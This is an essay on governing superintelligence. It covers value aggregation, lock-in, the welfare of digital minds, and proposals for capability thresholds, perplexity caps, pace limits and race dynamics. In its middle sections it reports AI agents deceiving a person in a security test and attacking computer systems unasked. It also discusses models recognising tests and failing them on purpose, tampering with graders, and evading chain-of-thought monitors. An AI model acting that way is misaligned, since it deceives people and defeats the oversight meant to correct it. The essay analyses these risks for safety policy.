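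But a hypothetical agreement doesn't bind people who never actually agreed. Rawls's method also assumes that people are free and equal. A government that rejects this assumption can still own many computer chips, and an agreement that leaves out that government may not constrain the developers who most need constraining.

### What people would want if they knew more

People sometimes ask for the wrong thing because they are mistaken. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, so handing him box A doesn't help him.

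Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should work out what people would want if they were better informed, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer maturing together. It would act only where these wishes agree. Agreement would depend on the strength of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The machine would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It would use this procedure only as a starting point, to work out what permanent arrangement people would prefer, which might be entirely different.

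The proposal can appeal even to rivals. Yudkowsky asks what advice an atheist could give to al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. Neither side would adopt the other's values, but both might agree to consult the improved wishes of all humanity, because each expects better-informed people to come round to its own view. Rival governments might accept the method for the same reason, at least while none of them knew the result.

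People who knew more might well still disagree, perhaps more sharply than before. Yudkowsky replies that the machine should then leave the options open, and should shut down safely if human wishes are too chaotic to work out. This avoids imposing a made-up answer, but the machine will have little to do if people's improved wishes diverge on most important questions.

There is also a political danger, since dictators often claim to know what the people really want. Yudkowsky accepts that humans should not use the method on each other. A politician who claims to follow someone's deeper wishes deserves no trust if that person has heard the argument and still disagrees. A developer would deserve no more trust than that politician unless outsiders could check its machine's calculation of people's wishes, and nobody yet knows how to do that calculation. A treaty could name improved wishes as an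 aim, but inspectors could not use them to check whether a developer had complied.

### A parliament of moral views

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, suggested a method for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The person imagines a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability of being true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Delegates for a theory with few seats can concede issues that matter little under that theory in return for winning on those that matter most. Someone who gave 90 per cent probability to egoism and 10 per cent to utilitarianism would mostly live selfishly, but might donate part of their income to reducing the risk of human extinction.

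Under ordinary majority voting, the delegates of a theory with 51 per cent of the seats could ignore all the others. The delegates therefore bargain believing that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to make concessions to a small minority. The parliament actually takes the option with the most votes. The deception works because the delegates are imaginary. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, point out that real delegates would notice it.

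Newberry and Ord illustrate the result with a diner, Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40 per cent probability to the view that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She gives 30 per cent to the view that pigs matter too but clams do not, 10 per cent to the view that all animals matter, and 20 per cent to a rule against eating pork. She would order the pie if she followed her most likely theory, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, at 50 per cent. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, which few delegates would choose first but none strongly opposes.

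When many people use the method, it needs a different way of allocating seats. Gabriel objects that people who assign different probabilities to the theories would still have to convince each other. The natural fix is to give each view seats according to how many people hold it. The parliament would then be much like a real one, including disputes about whom to count.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank options A, B and C. The first group ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the voters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. Newberry and Ord reply that the problem shrinks as the parliament bundles more decisions into one package, but a package covering everything would be too complicated for anyone to work out.

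Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, consider the parliament badly underspecified and use Nash bargaining to make it precise. In its simplest form, Nash bargaining multiplies the two sides' gains over having no deal and picks the option with the largest product. An option that gives one side 10 and the other 1 scores 10, while an option that gives each side 6 scores 36. The method favours compromise, but the result depends on what each side would have without a deal, so here too a likely winner of the race could demand more.

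Countries could divide the wealth from superintelligence, and each could spend its share on its own ideals. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss a similar approach, in which donors split their money between charities in proportion to their confidence in the moral theories that recommend each one. Philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. But countries would still need a single decision on whether anyone may build a particular weapon.

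### Is it hard to give a machine ethics?

Choosing the right ideals achieves nothing if engineers can't make a machine follow them. Bostrom considers making it do so very difficult. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) thinks that Bostrom exaggerates the difficulty, and that understanding ethics as people now understand it is one of the easier problems in AI. Davis reasons that a machine able to manipulate people would need to know what they consider moral, because people distrust anyone who seems to have no morals. If a machine understands human morality, he sees no great technical difficulty in making it comply.

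Davis suggests choosing a group of admirable people who are now dead and telling the machine, "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The machine could learn about them from biographies but could not manipulate their opinions. Davis offers this as a minimum standard that would prevent extermination and enslavement, and admits that it would work only once machines understand people very well.

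*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that a machine could understand human morality without adopting it, much as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. A machine's progress is also harder to check in ethics than in vision. People can easily tell whether a machine has recognised a cat, but they disagree about ethics, and a machine with bad ethics may be just as capable as one with good ethics. Developers who ask a machine how to make it trustworthy need some reason to trust its answer.

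Davis was right that understanding would come with general ability. Today's language models can discuss moral questions fluently, although nobody programmed in a definition of right and wrong. The reply is also right that understanding isn't enough. The Anthropic agent that invented false identities in a security test used its understanding of how people think to deceive a person.

Davis also opposes letting a superintelligence look for a better morality than ours, and would feel safer with a machine that followed the morality of 2014, or even of 1700. That preference would be sensible if the alternative were a machine that might decide to exterminate us, but making the morality of 1700 permanent would have been a disaster for enslaved people.

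### Lock-in and reversible choices

Lock-in means a decision or distribution of power that later generations cannot reverse. Past empires and creeds had no guarantee of lasting forever, because rulers died, soldiers changed sides and subjects rebelled. Automated police and soldiers could remove some of these obstacles to lock-in.

Bostrom argued in the early paper on AI ethics that a superintelligence with a clear top goal would not willingly replace it, since doing so would make the goal less likely to be achieved. He saw this as an advantage, because a friendly machine would stay friendly. But by the same argument, a machine whose makers gave it a slightly wrong idea of friendliness would keep that idea.

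Yudkowsky complained that people who propose great moral principles for AI never include an escape clause in case the principles are wrong. His remedy in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is to avoid irreversible steps at the start. For example, an arrangement that begins with humanity's collective wishes could later give each person control over their own affairs, whereas beginning with individual control might leave no way to correct mistakes in the rules between people.

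Some philosophers go further and propose a "long reflection", a period in which humanity makes itself safe and postpones irreversible choices until it has thought much harder about ethics. Gabriel mentions the idea that advanced AI might help with this thinking, but takes no position on how much.

Making humanity safe could itself create lock-in. Bostrom and colleagues say that if superintelligence made it cheap to build a device that could destroy humanity, preventing this might require intensive global surveillance or a single authority above all states. Such an authority could protect the reflection or end it. This is a strong reason to limit emergency powers in advance, though overly tight limits could prevent the authority from stopping the catastrophe.

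### The interests of digital minds

The common good principle calls for benefiting "all of humanity", which excludes any conscious software. Nobody knows whether AI systems can suffer. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "mind crime" for computation that is wrong in itself, for instance because it involves creating and mistreating a conscious mind.

They think people could easily commit this wrong without noticing. Policymakers have no experience considering software's welfare, and the idea may sound silly, as the first laws against animal cruelty did. A digital mind might have no face or voice to show distress, and the things that hurt it might differ from those that hurt an animal. Ordinary training methods can create and discard large numbers of agents, so a developer might cause suffering on a huge scale without intending to create a mind.

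The treatment of digital workers is a matter for international agreement because if only some countries require developers to treat them well, the work may move to countries with no rules. Since the evidence about consciousness is poor, a first agreement could make fairly modest demands, such as shared research, records of how developers treat their most advanced systems, and a ban on deliberately creating suffering. A full list of rights would be premature. Bostrom and colleagues note that even a highly intelligent machine might have no interest in avoiding what would be slavery for a human.

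Rapid copying of digital minds makes the problem harder. In many rich countries, people may have as many children as they like, and the state helps if the parents can't support them. That system would collapse if a parent could create a million children in an afternoon. If nobody limits copying, competition could push the income of digital workers down to the cost of running them, and employers might delete them as soon as they earned less than that. Bostrom and colleagues prefer limits on reproduction, which might require anyone who creates a new mind to first set aside enough money to give it a decent life.

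Copying digital minds would also threaten democracy. If one digital voter copied itself and every copy did the same each day, there would be about 134 million of them after 27 days, more than the population of Japan. A democracy would then have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let the rich buy elections by paying for copies. One form of unequal voting would make each new mind share its creator's vote, so that a family of copies never has more power than the original. This would stop vote-buying, but a mind with a millionth of a vote could reasonably complain that it is a second-class citizen.

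A parliament of moral views with seats based on headcount would have the same weakness, because the negotiators would first have to decide who counts.

### A treaty that fixes today's values for centuries

Suppose that in 2030 the United States, China and most other countries agree on a list of values that large majorities of their citizens hold. They sign a treaty that requires every superintelligence to enforce those values and forbids amendments for 300 years.

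Each government fears that a rival will build superintelligence first and impose its own ideology. Under the treaty, building it first would no longer let a government do that. A fixed text is also easier to inspect than a promise to think carefully about ethics.

But suppose governments had signed such a treaty in 1730, when slavery was legal in much of the world and very few people thought women should vote. A perfect enforcer would have stopped the abolitionists, who sometimes had to break the law. Even the reformers might have written a bad list of ideals. Yudkowsky observes that most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and that some might have doubted abolition itself if they had known it would lead to such marriages.

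A defender of the treaty can't assume that people have stopped making moral mistakes just because they now know better about slavery. Yudkowsky suggests that later generations might be horrified by something that seems normal today, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages or even sending children to school.

Good rules can also become bad when circumstances change. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a life sentence, which may be just when a prisoner has a few decades left but unjust if medicine allows people to live for centuries. A right to have as many children as one likes is reasonable for humans but unworkable for minds that can copy themselves.

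A better treaty would make a clause harder to change only where a mistake would do little harm. Later generations would lose very little if a permanent ban on torture turned out to be wrong, but a mistaken permanent definition of property or citizenship could trap billions of people or digital minds. Even bans would need room for interpretation, since somebody applying a ban on killing would have to decide whether it covers deleting a conscious program.

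The amendment procedure would need as much care as the list. Requiring unanimity would let the worst government block every improvement, while a bare majority could strip a minority of its protection. Requiring a large majority in two votes several years apart would be safer. Before relying on machines to enforce the treaty, the signatories would also have to test that the machines accept amendments, because the procedure would fail if they resisted the change.

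### The case against deferring

Whoever governs while a decision is postponed may use the time to make sure it goes their way. If one company or government controlled the most capable AI during a long reflection, it could influence what people read, whom they trusted and which proposals they heard. After 50 years of this, people might sincerely endorse its rule. An agreement to postpone would therefore have to limit the interim rulers' powers from the first day, and protect free speech and the right to remove them. China's refusal to ratify the covenant on political rights suggests that those terms would be hard to negotiate.

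Delay also harms those who suffer under present arrangements. Postponing the decision on whether digital minds matter, while companies run millions of copies, leaves the companies free to treat them however they like in the meantime. Similarly, a government that says it is still reflecting on human rights can go on mistreating the prisoners in its labour camps.

Some wrongs should be ruled out now, even though moral knowledge is incomplete. The clearest cases are slavery, genocide, torture and the use of AI to seize permanent power. Banning permanent seizures of power also helps keep choices open, because people can't revise earlier choices if a ruler has taken away their ability to act on new conclusions. But each additional ban rules out something that later generations might want, and governments will be tempted to present their own customs as moral certainties. A fair test for a permanent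 ban is whether people from very different traditions already accept it, and would still accept it if their rivals enforced it.

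## What due attention to safety would require

The Asilomar principles call for developers to take precautions in proportion to the expected harm. It would be hard to catch a developer breaking a promise to be careful, because even a company with a single safety researcher gives safety some attention. The promise restrains a developer only if someone turns it into a rule that outsiders can check.

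Most of the proposed rules are of three kinds. A duty of effort requires developers to do certain work, such as spending part of their budget on safety, testing each model or publishing a report. A capability threshold is a measured level of ability that a model may not pass until its developer shows that stated safeguards work. A limit on pace restricts how quickly developers may build stronger models or use them to develop their successors.

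Suppose a company finishes a model that passes every safety test. It refuses to help with weapons, stays inside the computer systems it has permission to use, and admits its mistakes. But it sometimes remarks in its written reasoning that a task looks artificial, so it may recognise tests, and nobody knows how it would act if it thought no one was watching. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that future AI systems must keep human values whether or not they believe that humans are supervising them.

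### Duties to spend, test and report

Duties of effort are the easiest rules to write and enforce. An auditor can add up a safety budget, or confirm that a company published its report before releasing a model. Safety tests can be demanding. The industry body Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a simulation in which novices attempt the core steps of a biological attack with and without access to the model, to measure how much the model raises their success rate.

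In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for a law with five elements. Three are duties of this kind: risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside the company.

A company can fulfil all these duties and still build something dangerous. Safety spending is also hard to classify. Training models on people's ratings of their answers is a form of alignment research, but it was also essential to the first AI assistants that companies could sell. Pachocki uses it to show how closely alignment and general progress are linked. A company could therefore count much of its ordinary product research towards a safety quota.

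The company in the example would meet every duty of effort, since it spent the money, ran the tests and published the results. A well-drafted duty to report wouldn't stop the release, but it would at least require the company to disclose the remarks about artificial tasks, which might lead a regulator to ask for more.

### Capability thresholds

Under a threshold rule, often called an if-then commitment, a developer whose model can do a certain dangerous thing must have certain protections in place before going further. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers name in advance abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

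Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that the approach suits people who disagree about the future. Someone who thinks dangerous abilities are decades away can accept the rule, because it requires few safeguards until a model has those abilities. But the rule depends on tests to detect them, and Open Philanthropy warned that capability evaluations were not on track for the role governments and companies expected them to play.

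Part of the difficulty is that a developer has to show its model can't do something. A low score on a hard exam used to be reasonable evidence of that. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, the exam shows only that their ability is at least as high as the exam can measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved, but models have begun to solve those too.

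A model that recognises a test may fail it on purpose, so failing to design a working pathogen does not prove that the model lacks the ability. Succeeding does prove the ability, whether or not the model believed it was being tested. Testers can make it harder for a model to hide an ability by training a copy of it to succeed at the task.

Good behaviour is harder to establish than ability. In 2026, during what Pachocki calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. The agents respected a boundary against manipulating humans but ignored the spirit of values they had learned in other settings, so their good conduct in one area was poor evidence of how they would behave in others.

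Whether a threshold would hold back the model in the example therefore depends on how the drafters define a safeguard. The model can go ahead if a clean record in behavioural tests is enough, but has to wait if the developer must show that it could detect misconduct even in a model trying to hide it.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence relative to people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed a new kind of threshold in *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their two principles for all frontier developers, there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

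This threshold concerns the distance between AI and people, while most others concern a particular danger, such as help with weapons. It would apply even to a machine with good intentions, because people can't correct a decision if they can't tell whether it was a mistake. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's argument that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

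The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as human abilities grow. "Human abilities" needs a careful definition. If it includes what people can do with AI assistants, every better assistant would raise the limit on the next model, and the limit would restrain very little.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is the right question to ask about the model in the example, because testers could answer it without relying on the model's own good conduct. They could deliberately make a copy of the model misbehave and count how often the monitors caught it.

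The best monitoring tool, reading a model's chain of thought, is becoming less reliable. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before answering. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning in training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down.

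### How perplexity measures a model

OpenAI favours perplexity as a measure of progress towards a threshold, and Altman and Brockman call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". Pachocki (2026) had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from one simple process, learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers should track how well their models do it.

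Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. During reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. Perplexity measures only the first stage, as follows:

1. Give the pretrained model some text that it did not see in training.
2. At each point in the text, record the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
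3. Take the logarithm of each probability, remove the minus sign, and average the results. This average is the log-perplexity, which researchers also call cross-entropy loss or pretraining loss.
4. Reverse the logarithm to get the perplexity.

Suppose the text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0, so lower is better.

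KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports the log-perplexity figures that Pachocki released, which OpenAI measured on its own internal code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had about 0.99. GPT-4, which could make good use of written reasoning, had about 0.91. Mathematical breakthroughs began with a model at about 0.76, and soon after OpenAI switched to it, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects more abilities of this importance between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

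Converting these logarithms to perplexity requires knowing their base. Cross-entropy loss normally uses the natural logarithm, in which case 0.76 means a perplexity of about 2.14. That is the uncertainty of a choice between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. In base 2, which information theorists often use, 0.76 would mean a perplexity of about 1.69.

Pachocki argues for perplexity as a measure because it has lasted. Models soon get nearly full marks on tests of particular skills, whereas OpenAI has used perplexity for years and has seen new abilities follow as it fell. He therefore proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide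 limits on AI models*, adds that the companies would agree on how to test models and check each other's safety claims.

Pachocki admits that a perplexity score doesn't measure what a model can do. It also doesn't measure how far a model is ahead of people, which OpenAI's first principle is supposed to limit. Someone would have to decide which score corresponds to "too far".

Another weakness is that nobody knows how low the score can go. Some text is impossible to predict, such as the arbitrary name a programmer gives a file, so the score can't reach zero. If the lowest possible log-perplexity were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same fall would remove about an eighth. A limit of 0.70 could therefore be cautious or reckless.

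### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves are comparable. A shared dataset could fix this, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could make one fairly easily. It would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train on it.

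Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's figures for four OpenAI models show how much that can be:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below 0.90, they could have built o3 but not GPT-4.5, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph in much the same way in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). By this measure, GPT-5.2 was hardly better pretrained than GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, so almost all of OpenAI's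 progress in that period came from something other than pretraining. Pretraining began to improve quickly again only with GPT-5.3.

Developers could also manipulate the number, for instance by changing the training method so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but because it gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, a single Z in the test text would make its perplexity infinite, and it would pass any cap. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but detecting subtler ones would require reading the training code and data.

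The last drawback is that a cap on pretraining alone will lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce a model that departs from human intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. An environment is flawed if, for example, a model can earn the reward by tampering with the program that grades it.

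A cap on pretraining would, however, slow the kind of progress that is hardest to monitor. Pachocki partly attributed the decline of chain-of-thought monitoring to better pretraining, which makes models more capable without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning may produce worse behavior, but more of what it adds may show up in reasoning that people can read. Neither company has published evidence that settles which danger is greater.

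Kaplan would track three things in addition to loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The second is most relevant to the model in the example, but a model that can recognise tests might also hide its skill at evasion.

### How much a perplexity cap would slow progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, to estimate the effect of a cap. Among reasoning models whose underlying pretrained models had the same perplexity, scores on a broad capability index rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether this is so, especially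 since companies under a cap would try much harder to improve models in other ways.

Larsen and colleagues think reinforcement learning alone may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could probably then build smarter ones despite the cap.

While a cap holds, companies will continue to discover better training methods that they can't fully use. Larsen and colleagues worry that if the cap is relaxed, a company breaks it, or a thief steals the methods, capabilities could jump most of the way to where they would have been without it. They would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well. That limit would be harder to police, since a new method can begin as an idea in someone's head.

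They still support the cap in its current form, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. A delay is useful in itself, and companies could add limits on reinforcement learning once they had accepted one common standard. I find this persuasive only if the cap is a first step, because a permanent limit on pretraining alone would steer developers towards the methods that Kaplan fears.

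### The limit, the checker and the penalty

OpenAI has not proposed a figure for the first limit. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman have not explained who would check that companies comply or what would happen to one that didn't. Stephen Downes, a writer on education and technology, described the proposal in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

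That is harsh, since OpenAI gave its competitors useful information by publishing its scores, and a first draft can leave out numbers. But the three gaps matter a great deal in practice. Suppose the limit were 0.70 and a company announced a model that scored 0.695. The company might say that the difference was measurement error, or that its monitoring already met the required standard. Its rivals would have to take its word or ignore the limit themselves, because there would be no agreed checker. The company would also lose little by being wrong, since there would be no penalty.

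Pachocki's September essay went further on this point than the November proposal. It called for "widely mandated safety bars" and suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

### Proposals to limit the pace

A limit on the pace of AI development is meant to give safety research time to catch up, and it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which ability is dangerous. The idea gained support quickly in 2026 as AI took on more of the work of building AI. In June, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated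 AI development but did not specify a speed.

In September, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a more capable group of agents could have done catastrophic damage in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. The three-step plan was for companies to admit outside evaluators, for democratic countries to coordinate standards and limits on the rate of progress, and for their governments then to seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

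Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study models that are able to deceive and cheat. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show such behaviour and researchers could have learned little from them about dangerous AI. He still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

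The November plan would require a developer that had trained a much stronger model to wait before using it to help build the next one. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) puts the proposed legal wait at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reported that the wait could get longer. The company also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

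Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait inadequate almost beyond words. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the right response is to stop the car. He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of greatest danger. Over six generations, waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower half of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants.

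Even those totals are probably too high, because the company can continue the research with the previous model during each wait. If the company sells the new model in the meantime, a rival can use it for research unless the same rule binds the rival.

The model in the example can't shorten a waiting period by behaving well in tests, which is an advantage over a threshold. The company could use the time to compare the model's conduct in tests with its conduct in limited everyday use. But after the 90 days, the company may put the model to work on its successor even if the company still doesn't know whether the good behaviour was genuine. A better rule would set a minimum wait and extend it until the developer had shown that its monitors could catch a model trying to deceive them.

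### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes the rules that govern it to suit itself. Large companies may welcome expensive safety rules because small competitors can't afford to follow them.

The suspicion is reasonable, because a company in the lead may gain if everyone slows down together. Karpf observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026) that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The favourable responses from Altman and Elon Musk don't remove the suspicion, since a common limit would spare all the leading companies some of the cost of competing.

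The terms of the plan are the best answer to Sacks. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want a weak national law that overrides stricter state laws and protects it from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei asking for the opposite. States could go further than the federal law in most areas, and a company that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. The waiting period would also burden the company with the strongest model the most.

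Audits and risk assessments don't cost less for smaller companies, so they would burden a start-up with 30 employees far more than Anthropic. Lawmakers could address this by applying these heavier duties only to models near the frontier, whoever builds them.

Karpf doubts that the AI industry should police itself, which is a reason to have public officials set the pace, not a reason to have no limit. The companies may need those officials anyway. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult without government support, since competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.

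## Why a developer's promise may fail when rivals do not share it

A company that adopts strict safety rules alone spends money and computing power on tests that its competitors can skip, and it may wait weeks for the results while a rival trains its next model. If the rival builds superintelligence first, the careful company's rules won't apply to that system. The company may therefore relax its rules to keep up, which gives the rival a reason to relax its own. Researchers call this the race dynamic, in which each developer cuts safety work for fear that a rival will finish first. It can arise even if every developer made its promises sincerely.

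### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Suppose two developers can each either be careful or race. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of them, and the other faces the same choice. The numbers in the first two rows come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), where only their order is meant to matter.

| The developer's choice | Rival is careful | Rival races |
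|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 3 | 0 |
| Race (prisoner's dilemma) | 4 | 1 |
| Race (stag hunt) | 2 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets one unit more by racing than by being careful, whatever its rival does. Both developers therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Exchanging promises doesn't help, because each developer gains by breaking its promise even if it is certain the other will keep its own.

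The stag hunt changes only the payoff for racing against a careful rival, which falls to 2, perhaps because a rushed superintelligence could kill its own makers. Each developer then does best by matching its rival, so it still does best to race if the rival races. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, but who each chase a hare if they doubt the others. If a developer believes that its rival will be careful with probability *p*, caution is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so it will be careful if *p* is more than one half.

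The two games require different agreements. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has to make racing less rewarding, which takes a penalty of more than 1 unit, or more than 2 if inspectors catch only half of the cheats. In the stag hunt, each developer mainly needs to see that the other is being careful, so outside evaluators and shared test results might be enough without a penalty.

Public statements can't show which game the developers are in, because in both games a developer prefers universal caution to a universal race and so has a reason to call for everyone to slow down. The difference would appear only in what a developer did once it was sure its rivals had slowed down.

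### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Real developers can choose how careful to be, and there are more than two of them. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race with these rules:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first.
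4. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Skipping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so skill decides most races when µ is large.

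Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the cut gains the team ε*se*/µ. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = µ/(*en*).

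| What each team knows | The winner's safety level | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) |
| Only its own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*µ/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] |
| Everyone's capability, with a gap Δ between the best two | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] |

The formulas for the chance of disaster hold when µ is below *en* in the first row, *en* − *e* + 1 in the second and *e* in the third. Above those levels, the chance is zero in the first row and (*en* − *e* + 1)^*n* / [(*n* + 1)µ^*n*] in the second. In the third row, the term (µ − *e*)^(*n*+1) / [*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*] is added to the formula.

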